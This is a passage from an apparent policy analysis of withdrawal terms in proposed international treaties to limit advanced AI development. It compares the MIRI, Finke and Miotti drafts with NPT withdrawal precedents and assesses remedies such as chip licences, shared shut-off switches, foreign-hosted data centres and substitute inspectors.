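The earlier version protects better against abuse, but it also lets a single government veto an amendment that the others urgently need. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can adapt the treaty faster. But the earlier version already allows fast changes to technical limits, so they didn't need to remove the members' veto over the rest of the treaty to get that speed.

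### A treaty that expires

Finke begins with a different question, which is how an agreement to limit AI should end. He judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria:

- accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the real risk
- how much sovereignty it leaves to the members
- whether they can verify that somebody has met it
- precedent in earlier treaties.

He ranks accuracy first in importance and sovereignty second. A right to withdraw over extraordinary events scores high on sovereignty but low on accuracy, presumably because a state can leave whether or not AI has become safe.

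Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely continuing AI development, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

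The expiry date would itself be a check on the authority. Under the MIRI draft, an authority that treated members badly could continue indefinitely, as long as the United States and China were satisfied with it. Under Finke's plan, it would need the members' agreement to continue after five years, so a mistreated member could demand reforms without having to leave. He suggests, however, that if unanimity seemed unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. Members outside that group would lose this bargaining power.

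A known end date also helps anyone who wants to race. Finke warns that AI developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing. They could also lobby governments on the renewal decision. Because the whole agreement would expire, members that wanted to replace a bad inspectorate would also put the ban at risk.

Finke also gives a reason for letting members leave before the agreement ends. A government's view of the risks and benefits of AI will probably change faster than its views on most subjects, so it will want to be able to leave if that happens. If the agreement restricts it too much, it becomes more likely to cheat. This is close to Helfer's argument that states that can't leave a treaty break it in secret. Finke's argument supports easier exit for states that have changed their minds about AI, but not for states that the inspectors have mistreated.

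Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically reach the frontier of AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is an awkward example, since it let any member leave without giving a reason, and Japan did. It supports his position only in that no member could leave until nearly fifteen years after it was signed.

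The omission would also remove the check where members might need it most, because an authority that no outside country could challenge would have more power over its members than one with a rival. A mistreated member would have no clear right to leave for up to five years. Finke's case for the clause depends almost entirely on what outsiders might do, so he doesn't really address this danger.

### Twelve months or four?

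MIRI's twelve-month notice period protects the remaining members from the departing state by allowing time to remove its chips and certify the result. Finke's period is four months, so that members are not stuck in the agreement while an outsider catches up. He imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre, which has taken roughly four months at the fastest so far. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample.

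As a rough calculation, suppose the outsider needs about nine months, as in the earlier example, and spends the first four building its data centre. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free under Finke's rule just as the outsider started training. Under the MIRI draft, it would be bound until about three months after the outsider finished, and by then it would have no large clusters left for competing with the outsider.

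So Article XV is almost useless to a member that wants to respond to an outsider. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to stop the outsider instead, by denying it chips and, if necessary, using Protective Actions. If that worked, no member would need to leave quickly. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power, but acknowledges that this assumption might fail if members monitored chips on a large scale.

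The two proposals therefore differ mainly over whether a coalition can control the supply of chips. If it can, the longer period seems better because the departing member is then the greater danger, but otherwise a year is too long. Finke's shorter period also has a serious drawback. His proposal doesn't require a departing state to give up anything, so a member that wanted to race could keep all its data centres and give everyone else only four months to prepare.

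### Other treaty texts

An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), stays much closer to the NPT. It proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the figure MIRI later used, and drew on the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 2023 blueprint, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. A state could leave over extraordinary events with six months' notice and a written statement describing them. It would send the notice to the UN Secretary-General, who has no part in the inspections.

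Miotti's draft only commits members to negotiate a monitoring authority in good faith, and until then they report their own large concentrations of chips. A government that disliked a proposed agency could therefore hold out for better terms while staying in the ban, which it can't do under the MIRI draft. Verification would be weak in the meantime. The draft also doesn't restrict what a departing state does with its chips, so a state with large data centres could exceed the limit within hours of its notice expiring.

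| Draft | Duration | Notice | Written reasons | Departing state's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | 12 months, to the Technical Body | Not required | Must be removed or made inoperable |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Unlimited | 12 months, to the agency | Not required | Must be removed or made inoperable |
| Finke | Five years, with a possible two more | Four months | Not specified | No restriction proposed |
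| Miotti | No end date | Six months, to the UN Secretary-General | Required | No restriction |

Governments have so far agreed to much less. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature on 5 September 2024, which *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* (2024) describes as the first of its kind. The treaty deals with human rights violations and has no inspectorate. A state that left would not escape any inspections or have to surrender any data centres, so even a very easy exit would carry little of the danger that worries MIRI.

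### Would a superpower accept MIRI's terms?

One criticism of MIRI's withdrawal terms is that they are underdeveloped. Article XV leaves several important questions open:

- Does the withdrawal take effect if the state refuses to surrender its chips?
- Who decides whether it has cooperated enough?
- Can it suspend its notice and use it again later, as North Korea claimed to do?
- If the United States or China gives notice, does it keep its veto on the Council for the next twelve months?

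The veto probably matters most, because a departing superpower that kept it could refuse to approve any destination for its chips and block a finding that it had broken the treaty. MIRI's researchers accept that the terms need work. In the earlier version, they say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that they expect experts to review the text.

A more basic objection is that no superpower would sign away power it could never take back. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, even though the United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was in place. The United States and China might distrust each other at least as much now.

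MIRI replies that the treaty presupposes leaders who already fear superintelligence. Joining would give them access to chips and safe AI, and reduce the danger that somebody else builds superintelligence. If they stayed out, they would lose access to chips, face trade restrictions and risk sabotage. Leaders who saw the choice that way would not find it attractive to refuse to join or to leave, whatever the wording of Article XV.

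This reply is convincing for most countries, but much less so for the two that matter most, the United States and China, which supply most of the coalition's power to punish outsiders. If the United States left, the remaining members would have to deny chips to the country whose companies design most of them. If China left, it would still have a growing chip industry. Using force against either would mean attacking a nuclear power.

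The objection is also partly wrong, because a superpower on the Council would keep its veto over the authority, though it could not lift the ban alone.

The duty to surrender chips is much harder for a superpower to accept. An American president who signed the MIRI draft would be promising that, if a later president wanted to leave, the United States would first dismantle its large data centres while China kept its own. China would have to make the same promise. It is hard to imagine the Senate approving this, and almost as hard to imagine either government keeping its word once relations were bad enough that it wanted to leave. The rule would then mainly bind the countries without a veto, because they are too weak to resist it.

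## Can a treaty allow withdrawal without allowing a race?

The MIRI draft would slow a race by making a departing state surrender its chips, but that gives a mistreated member little reason to leave. Finke's plan would let a member keep all its data centres, which makes leaving easier but does less to prevent a race. Diplomats and lawyers have faced a similar choice since North Korea left the NPT. Most of their proposals accept the right to withdraw but try to limit what a state can do with its equipment afterwards. Similar limits could apply to AI chips, as could some that would be impossible with uranium.

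### Review by the Security Council

The Security Council let North Korea's notice period run out in 2003 without acting. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argued in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* that the Council already had the authority to stop a withdrawal. They relied on the NPT's requirements that a withdrawing state notify the Council and give its reasons. When Brazil objected to these requirements, the Soviet delegate agreed that they limited the right to leave, but said the Council's responsibility for international peace justified them. In Bunn and Rhinelander's view, the NPT's members have therefore accepted that the Council may delay, forbid or set conditions on a dangerous withdrawal.

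The NPT gives the UN Security Council no veto over withdrawal, so the Council's power to restrain a state that leaves must come mainly from the UN Charter. A state might then leave the treaty lawfully and still have to obey a Council order not to build a bomb.

Several proposals would have made the review start automatically. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted every withdrawal notice to trigger a review, and a UN panel of former ministers and presidents wanted an immediate check on whether the departing state had kept its promises, as Bunn and Rhinelander report. The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) proposed that the Council also consider a special inspection each time. It would also have counted the three months from the day the state sent its written notice to all the parties and the Council, which would have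 ruled out North Korea's one-day exit.

In September 2009 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, in which it promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay" (United Nations, *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, 2009). No state has given notice since, so the promise is untested, and the Council could still fail to agree even if it met the same day.

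A similar rule in an AI treaty would do little to stop the United States or China, since each could veto any action against itself. The one real advantage of review for other members is that a state with a grievance gets a hearing outside the inspectorate.

Some proposed restrictions on withdrawal would stop it from serving as a check on inspectors. Under the European proposal, a state that left because of the inspectors might have to admit them for a special inspection as it withdrew. Germany wanted to bar withdrawal by any state that "is or is alleged to be" breaking the treaty, so an inspectorate could have kept a member in by accusing it of a violation. Another proposal would have required a state to prove full compliance before leaving, which would have given inspectors nearly the same power to keep it in.

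### Penalties agreed in advance

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, wanted the Council to settle its response before it had a particular country to argue about. Goldschmidt (2020), in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, accepts that nobody can deny states the right to leave, and concludes that others should dissuade them beforehand. His main proposal was a binding Council resolution that named no country. Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, summarises its terms. According to Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, the resolution would have:

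- given the IAEA wider inspection rights in any state that it found in breach of its safeguards
- kept the most sensitive plants in a departing state under permanent safeguards
- forbidden the state to use plants and material that had been under safeguards to make weapons.

Goldschmidt offered two versions of the trigger. In the broad one, any notice of withdrawal would count as a threat to international peace, which would make sanctions possible. The narrow one would apply only if the IAEA had already found the state in breach.

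The broad version badly weakens the check on the agency because it treats an honest protester and a cheat alike. The narrow version is better because a member in good standing could leave without an automatic penalty. But it gives the agency a reason to find a troublesome member in breach before that member can leave. An AI treaty that copied the narrow version would need someone other than the agency to confirm the breach.

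The Council has never adopted either version. Ford blames three groups of states. Iran, and perhaps Turkey and Saudi Arabia, wanted to keep the option of withdrawing themselves. Russia and China, he argues, tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, objected that the NPT already favours the nuclear powers, and that making withdrawal harder would bind everyone else to an unfair bargain. Even proposals aimed only at violators did not persuade them.

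Ford judges Moscow and Beijing harshly, and his account doesn't fit very well with the fact that Russia now wants to keep Iran in the NPT. His explanation of the non-aligned states' resistance is more useful here, because members without a vote under the MIRI draft would probably resist making withdrawal harder for the same reason.

Ford does not want to block every withdrawal either. He thinks it would be unfair to change the terms states signed, and he can imagine a sound reason to leave. If American security guarantees collapsed and Russia or China was about to invade Poland or Taiwan, he would not tell the threatened country to give up its existence for the sake of the treaty. He considered such cases extremely rare and thought no actual or threatened withdrawal had come close, but he wrote before the attacks on Iran's nuclear plants.

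His alternative is for like-minded governments to act without the Council. They would pass laws imposing sanctions on any state that left after violating the NPT, and strengthen their alliances so that no ally felt it had to leave. This would avoid the Russian and Chinese vetoes. However, each government could decide for itself that a departing state had violated the treaty, so that state's rivals would be judging it.

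### Safeguards that survive exit

Some older IAEA safeguards agreements, like the one North Korea signed in 1977, cover a particular plant or shipment and stay in force when a state leaves the NPT. In *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole*, Goldschmidt (2015) proposed that states sign such agreements for all their uranium enrichment and plutonium separation plants. The agreements would be suspended while a state belonged to the NPT and take effect on the day it left. An agreement would end only once the equipment and material it covered had been sent abroad or were no longer usable.

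A state that wanted a bomb would then have to either build new plants, which takes time, or misuse the old ones and break a second agreement. Goldschmidt expected the objection that a state leaving the NPT wouldn't respect other agreements. He replied that leaving may be lawful and even legitimate, whereas misusing a plant under permanent safeguards would be an undisputed violation that justified Council action.

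This reply is persuasive about the law but weaker about how states behave, because North Korea expelled its inspectors while they still had a legal right to be there. Goldschmidt hoped that Germany, Japan and the Netherlands would volunteer first, which might persuade Brazil and Argentina to follow, but he admitted in 2015 that the idea had not yet gained much support.

For AI, each large data centre could have its own agreement that stayed in force after the owner left the treaty. A departing state could keep running commercial AI while inspectors checked that it was not training forbidden models. This is far gentler than the MIRI draft, which requires the site to be dismantled. But a state that left because of the inspectors would gain almost nothing if the same inspectors stayed.

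### Taking the equipment back

A supplier can also sell equipment on condition that the buyer returns it after leaving the treaty. Resolution 1887 encourages nuclear suppliers to reserve the right to take equipment back, and urges them to require lasting safeguards on whatever they have sold. These requests are not binding and don't cover what a country builds for itself. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that North Korea copied its reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it from its own mines, so it is unclear what it would have had to return.

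The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, went a little further in its 2013 guidelines, which tell suppliers not to transfer enrichment or plutonium separation plants unless the buyer accepts safeguards "in perpetuity". Officials from several member countries told Goldschmidt they would apply this rule by requiring a buyer that left the NPT to sign a new agreement with the IAEA. If the buyer refused, the supplier could demand the equipment back and send its own inspectors in the meantime. Goldschmidt thought it unrealistic to expect a government that had just expelled the IAEA to accept any of this, so he wanted buyers to sign the agreement before delivery.

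Such conditions might work better for AI, at least at first, because most countries have to import their chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would not export advanced chips in large quantities to a country unless an international agency had found it compliant. This would stop new deliveries but leave a departing state with the chips it already had. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that shared export controls can be enforced once a country decides to break them. The power to withhold chips would belong to the few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, and those countries could withdraw from the treaty and keep their factories.

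### Spreading the plants among countries

The Baruch Plan of 1946 grew out of a slightly earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. A group of advisers under David Lilienthal, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the report for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department. They doubted that inspectors could police dangerous plants under national control, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run those plants itself.

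They also assumed that some state might one day seize the plants on its soil, so they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries to prevent any state from gaining a decisive lead that way. A seizure would clearly warn the other countries, which would have plants to respond with. Governments never tried the plan. ElBaradei revived part of it at the 2009 Council meeting, where he called for multinational control of nuclear fuel production because a growing number of states could build weapons quickly if they left the NPT.

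Suppose the authority kept a balance by spreading a million H100s equally among ten countries. A country that seized its share would have 100,000 and would need about 145 days for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the large 2025 run in the earlier calculations. The other nine countries together could do the same run in about 16 days. A country that wanted to win a race would therefore have little reason to start one.

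This balance works by leaving every country able to race. In 1946, the other countries could have responded to a seizure by building bombs, and the prospect of those bombs might have deterred it. But if superintelligence is a catastrophe whoever builds it, responding in kind only brings the catastrophe sooner. The plan does preserve some check on the authority, since each host country could threaten to seize the plants on its territory.

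Scher and colleagues mention a different arrangement, in which members would place their data centres in third countries. If a member withdrew, others could confiscate or destroy its data centres without entering its territory. This arrangement suits AI better than nuclear power, because people can use a model over a network from thousands of kilometres away.

Companies already build data centres abroad for commercial reasons, but rival governments have never done so to guarantee their good behaviour. They would surely refuse to put military or intelligence computing there. The host country would also gain considerable power, because it could cut off a member over an unrelated quarrel or seize the chips. A small country with few AI researchers might be the safest host, though it would be the easiest for a great power to bully.

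### Locks and switches

AI chips could also have a lock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence in the form of a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another key. Engineers could build the mechanism the paper describes, which has a single licence provider. A treaty could instead require several governments to approve each new key, so that a departing state's chips would shut down or slow automatically once their keys ran out. No multi-government licence is in use today, and the chips already in data centres were not designed for one.

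Much would depend on how much computation each licence allowed. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP in a month. A monthly licence for that many chips would cover a hundred times the MIRI draft's training limit, but only a fifth of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even a daily licence would cover more than three times the limit. Licences could stop a very large run partway, but on a big site they couldn't prevent a breach of the threshold unless somebody also checked what the chips were doing. A state planning to leave could also try to hoard licences. Its engineers would have physical access to the chips while they tried to break the lock.

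Shorter licences slow a race more, but they give more power to whoever issues them. Hospitals, banks and armies would depend on a foreign approval that might not arrive next week. Requiring several approvals helps only up to a point. Suppose there are n licence holders and a chip needs approval from k of them:

- A departing state can keep its chips running if k holders support it.
- Hostile governments can cut off an innocent member if n − k + 1 holders refuse.

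If all five holders had to approve, a racing state would need every holder's approval, but any one holder could shut down a member it disliked by refusing. If two approvals were enough, it would take four refusals to cut off an innocent member, but a racing state that was itself a holder would need only one other holder's approval. No number of required approvals solves both problems. Three out of five is a reasonable compromise if the holders are independent of one another, which would be hard to arrange in a treaty led by two superpowers.

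A shut-off device would act faster than an expiring licence. Two rivals could each hold a switch that disabled the other's large data centres, or share one that disabled both sides' at once. Nothing like this exists between governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a coordinated "Off Switch" as a matter for research, and asks how countries might move to one from a situation in which each restrains the others by threatening sabotage. It also raises the idea of banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines, where other countries could not watch or reach them.

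If each side could switch off the other's AI, either could cripple the other's economy without warning, and a government that feared this might strike first. A shared switch that stops everyone's AI is safer between equals, since it also hurts whoever uses it. It might even serve as a check on the authority, because a mistreated member could use it without leaving the treaty. But a country with few data centres would lose little by using it and could use the threat for blackmail. The switch would also be an obvious target for hackers.

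### Why a costly exit weakens the check

Most of these remedies make leaving the treaty less attractive to a state, so they also weaken its threat to leave. But the appeal of leaving has two parts. One is the value of ordinary life outside the treaty, including trade and commercial AI. The other is the chance of winning a race, which matters only to a state that would join one.

A good remedy would remove the chance of winning a race from the value of leaving, but keep the value of ordinary life outside. Suppose, in the invented units used earlier, that ordinary life outside is worth 2 to any state and the chance of winning a race adds 7 for a hopeful one. A perfect lock on large training runs would cut the hopeful state's outside option from 9 to 2 and leave the cautious state's at 2. If the treaty also promised that a state leaving in good standing could keep its commercial AI, both might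 get 5 from leaving. Leaving would then be worth less than before to the hopeful state, which would leave to race, and more to the cautious state, which would leave in protest.

The surrender of chips in the MIRI draft fails this test because it takes away both parts of the outside option. Licences and foreign hosts could pass in principle, if whoever controls them kept approving ordinary use for a state that had left. But they might well be controlled by the governments whose abuse drove the state out, so ordinary use is secure only if somebody else controls access to it.

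### Changing inspectors and keeping the ban

A treaty could let a member dismiss the authority's inspectors, provided it admitted another inspector at once and remained bound by the ban on superintelligence. The United States did something partly similar in 2005, when it withdrew from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over consular rights disputes, though it accepted no other court. Argentina and Brazil have had a joint nuclear inspectorate working alongside the IAEA since the early 1990s, so a second set of inspectors is possible.

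Requiring a departing state to accept or refuse a named inspector by a fixed date would also help other governments understand why it was leaving, because a state with a secret programme has reason to refuse every inspector. North Korea faced no such requirement in 2003, and its conditional offer of separate verification revealed little.

The authority would still have reason to fear a withdrawal, because it would lose access, money and prestige, and other members might follow. A cautious state's threat to leave would also be believable, since leaving wouldn't start a race.

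A departing state could seek out the most lenient substitute inspector, so the members would have to agree, when they signed the treaty, on a short list for it to choose from. The old inspectors' cameras and seals would have to stay in place until the new ones took over. Somebody would have to pay for a second body of experts that might do nothing for years. The substitute should probably tell the remaining members only whether the state was complying, because a state that had left over espionage would gain little if its secrets went to the same governments as before.

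The arrangement seems best suited to countries such as Brazil, France or Japan. The United States and China would each want its own people inside the other's data centres, and neither would readily trust a neutral inspector to confirm that the other was not racing. Nobody could force a great power to admit the substitute inspector.

### Leaving together

A treaty could also let states leave only in groups, for example when five members give notice at the same time. This would deny a lawful exit to a single state that wanted to race, while giving strong leverage to a group with a shared complaint. African governments found they had such leverage when they threatened to leave the International Criminal Court together in 2013. Neither the NPT nor the MIRI draft has a rule like this.

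If withdrawal required five members to leave together, a clever authority would mistreat one member at a time, because a lone victim would have to persuade four others to give up their own benefits. A great power could recruit four others more easily by pressuring dependent allies to sign, and the treaty would then lose a whole bloc at once. The drafters could require that the five come from different regions or alliances, but a determined superpower might still find enough governments.

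Joint action looks more promising for changing the inspectorate than for leaving the ban. For instance, five complaints could be enough to suspend a director or trigger an outside audit, while the limits on training stayed in force. A racing state and its allies would gain little from this if inspections continued during the audit.

### Fixed terms and renewal

An expiring treaty such as Finke's gives members a regular chance to demand reforms, but it puts the ban at risk every time the treaty comes up for renewal. The NPT began with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Some non-aligned states say they agreed to the extension in return for a promise of disarmament. Ford rejects that reading, but either way, those states can no longer demand anything in exchange for renewing the treaty.

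Much of the outcome would depend on the voting rule. The NPT's 1995 extension needed only a majority of the members. Its review conferences usually try to reach consensus, and the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the May conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. A major reason was a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. If the NPT's survival had depended on consensus, the treaty might have lapsed when the 2015 conference failed, although governments would perhaps have compromised with so much at stake. A majority vote protects the ban better but gives little protection to a mistreated minority.

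A treaty would be safer if the ban were permanent and only the inspectorate's mandate came up for renewal. Even then, monitoring can lapse. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed the following month, although the sanctions remained in force. An AI treaty would need a rule that the old inspectors, or substitutes from an agreed list, continue until the members approve a new mandate. Members that benefit from the old inspectors could then delay approval, so the inspectors' extra time should be short.

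Bunn and Rhinelander mention a voluntary version, in which members publicly give up the right to withdraw until the next review conference, normally five years away. This would reassure other members with little sacrifice, and each state would regain the right if the inspectors behaved badly. But a state that planned to race in the sixth year could make the promise honestly.

The scores below are judgements and assume that governments apply each remedy as its designers intend.

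| Remedy | Does it slow a race? | Does it keep the check? | Who gains power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic Security Council review | Only if the permanent members agree | Mostly, unless an accusation can block exit | The permanent members |
| Penalties agreed in advance | Somewhat, by deterrence | Weakly; better if only violators pay | The Council and whoever finds a breach |
| Safeguards that survive exit | Somewhat, by exposing misuse | Hardly, if the same inspectors stay | The inspectorate |
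| Return of supplied equipment | Yes for importers, little for chipmakers | Weakly | Supplier countries |
| Plants spread among countries | Deters a lone racer but equips the rest | Partly | Host countries |
| Data centres in third countries | Yes, if the hosts stand firm | Weakly | Host countries |
| Chips that need several approvals | Yes for very large runs, if the lock holds | Weakly | Licence holders |
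| Mutual shut-off devices | Yes, if they work | Partly, between equals | Whoever holds a switch |
| New inspector, same ban | Yes, while the new inspector has access | Yes, for most members | The substitute and those who list it |
| Exit only in groups | Yes, against a lone racer that obeys the law | For groups, but not for a lone victim | Blocs and states with dependent allies |
| Whole treaty expires unless renewed | No, if renewal fails | Yes, at each renewal | Members whose votes are needed |
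| Only the inspectors' mandate expires | Yes, if inspections never lapse | Yes, at each renewal | Members whose votes are needed |
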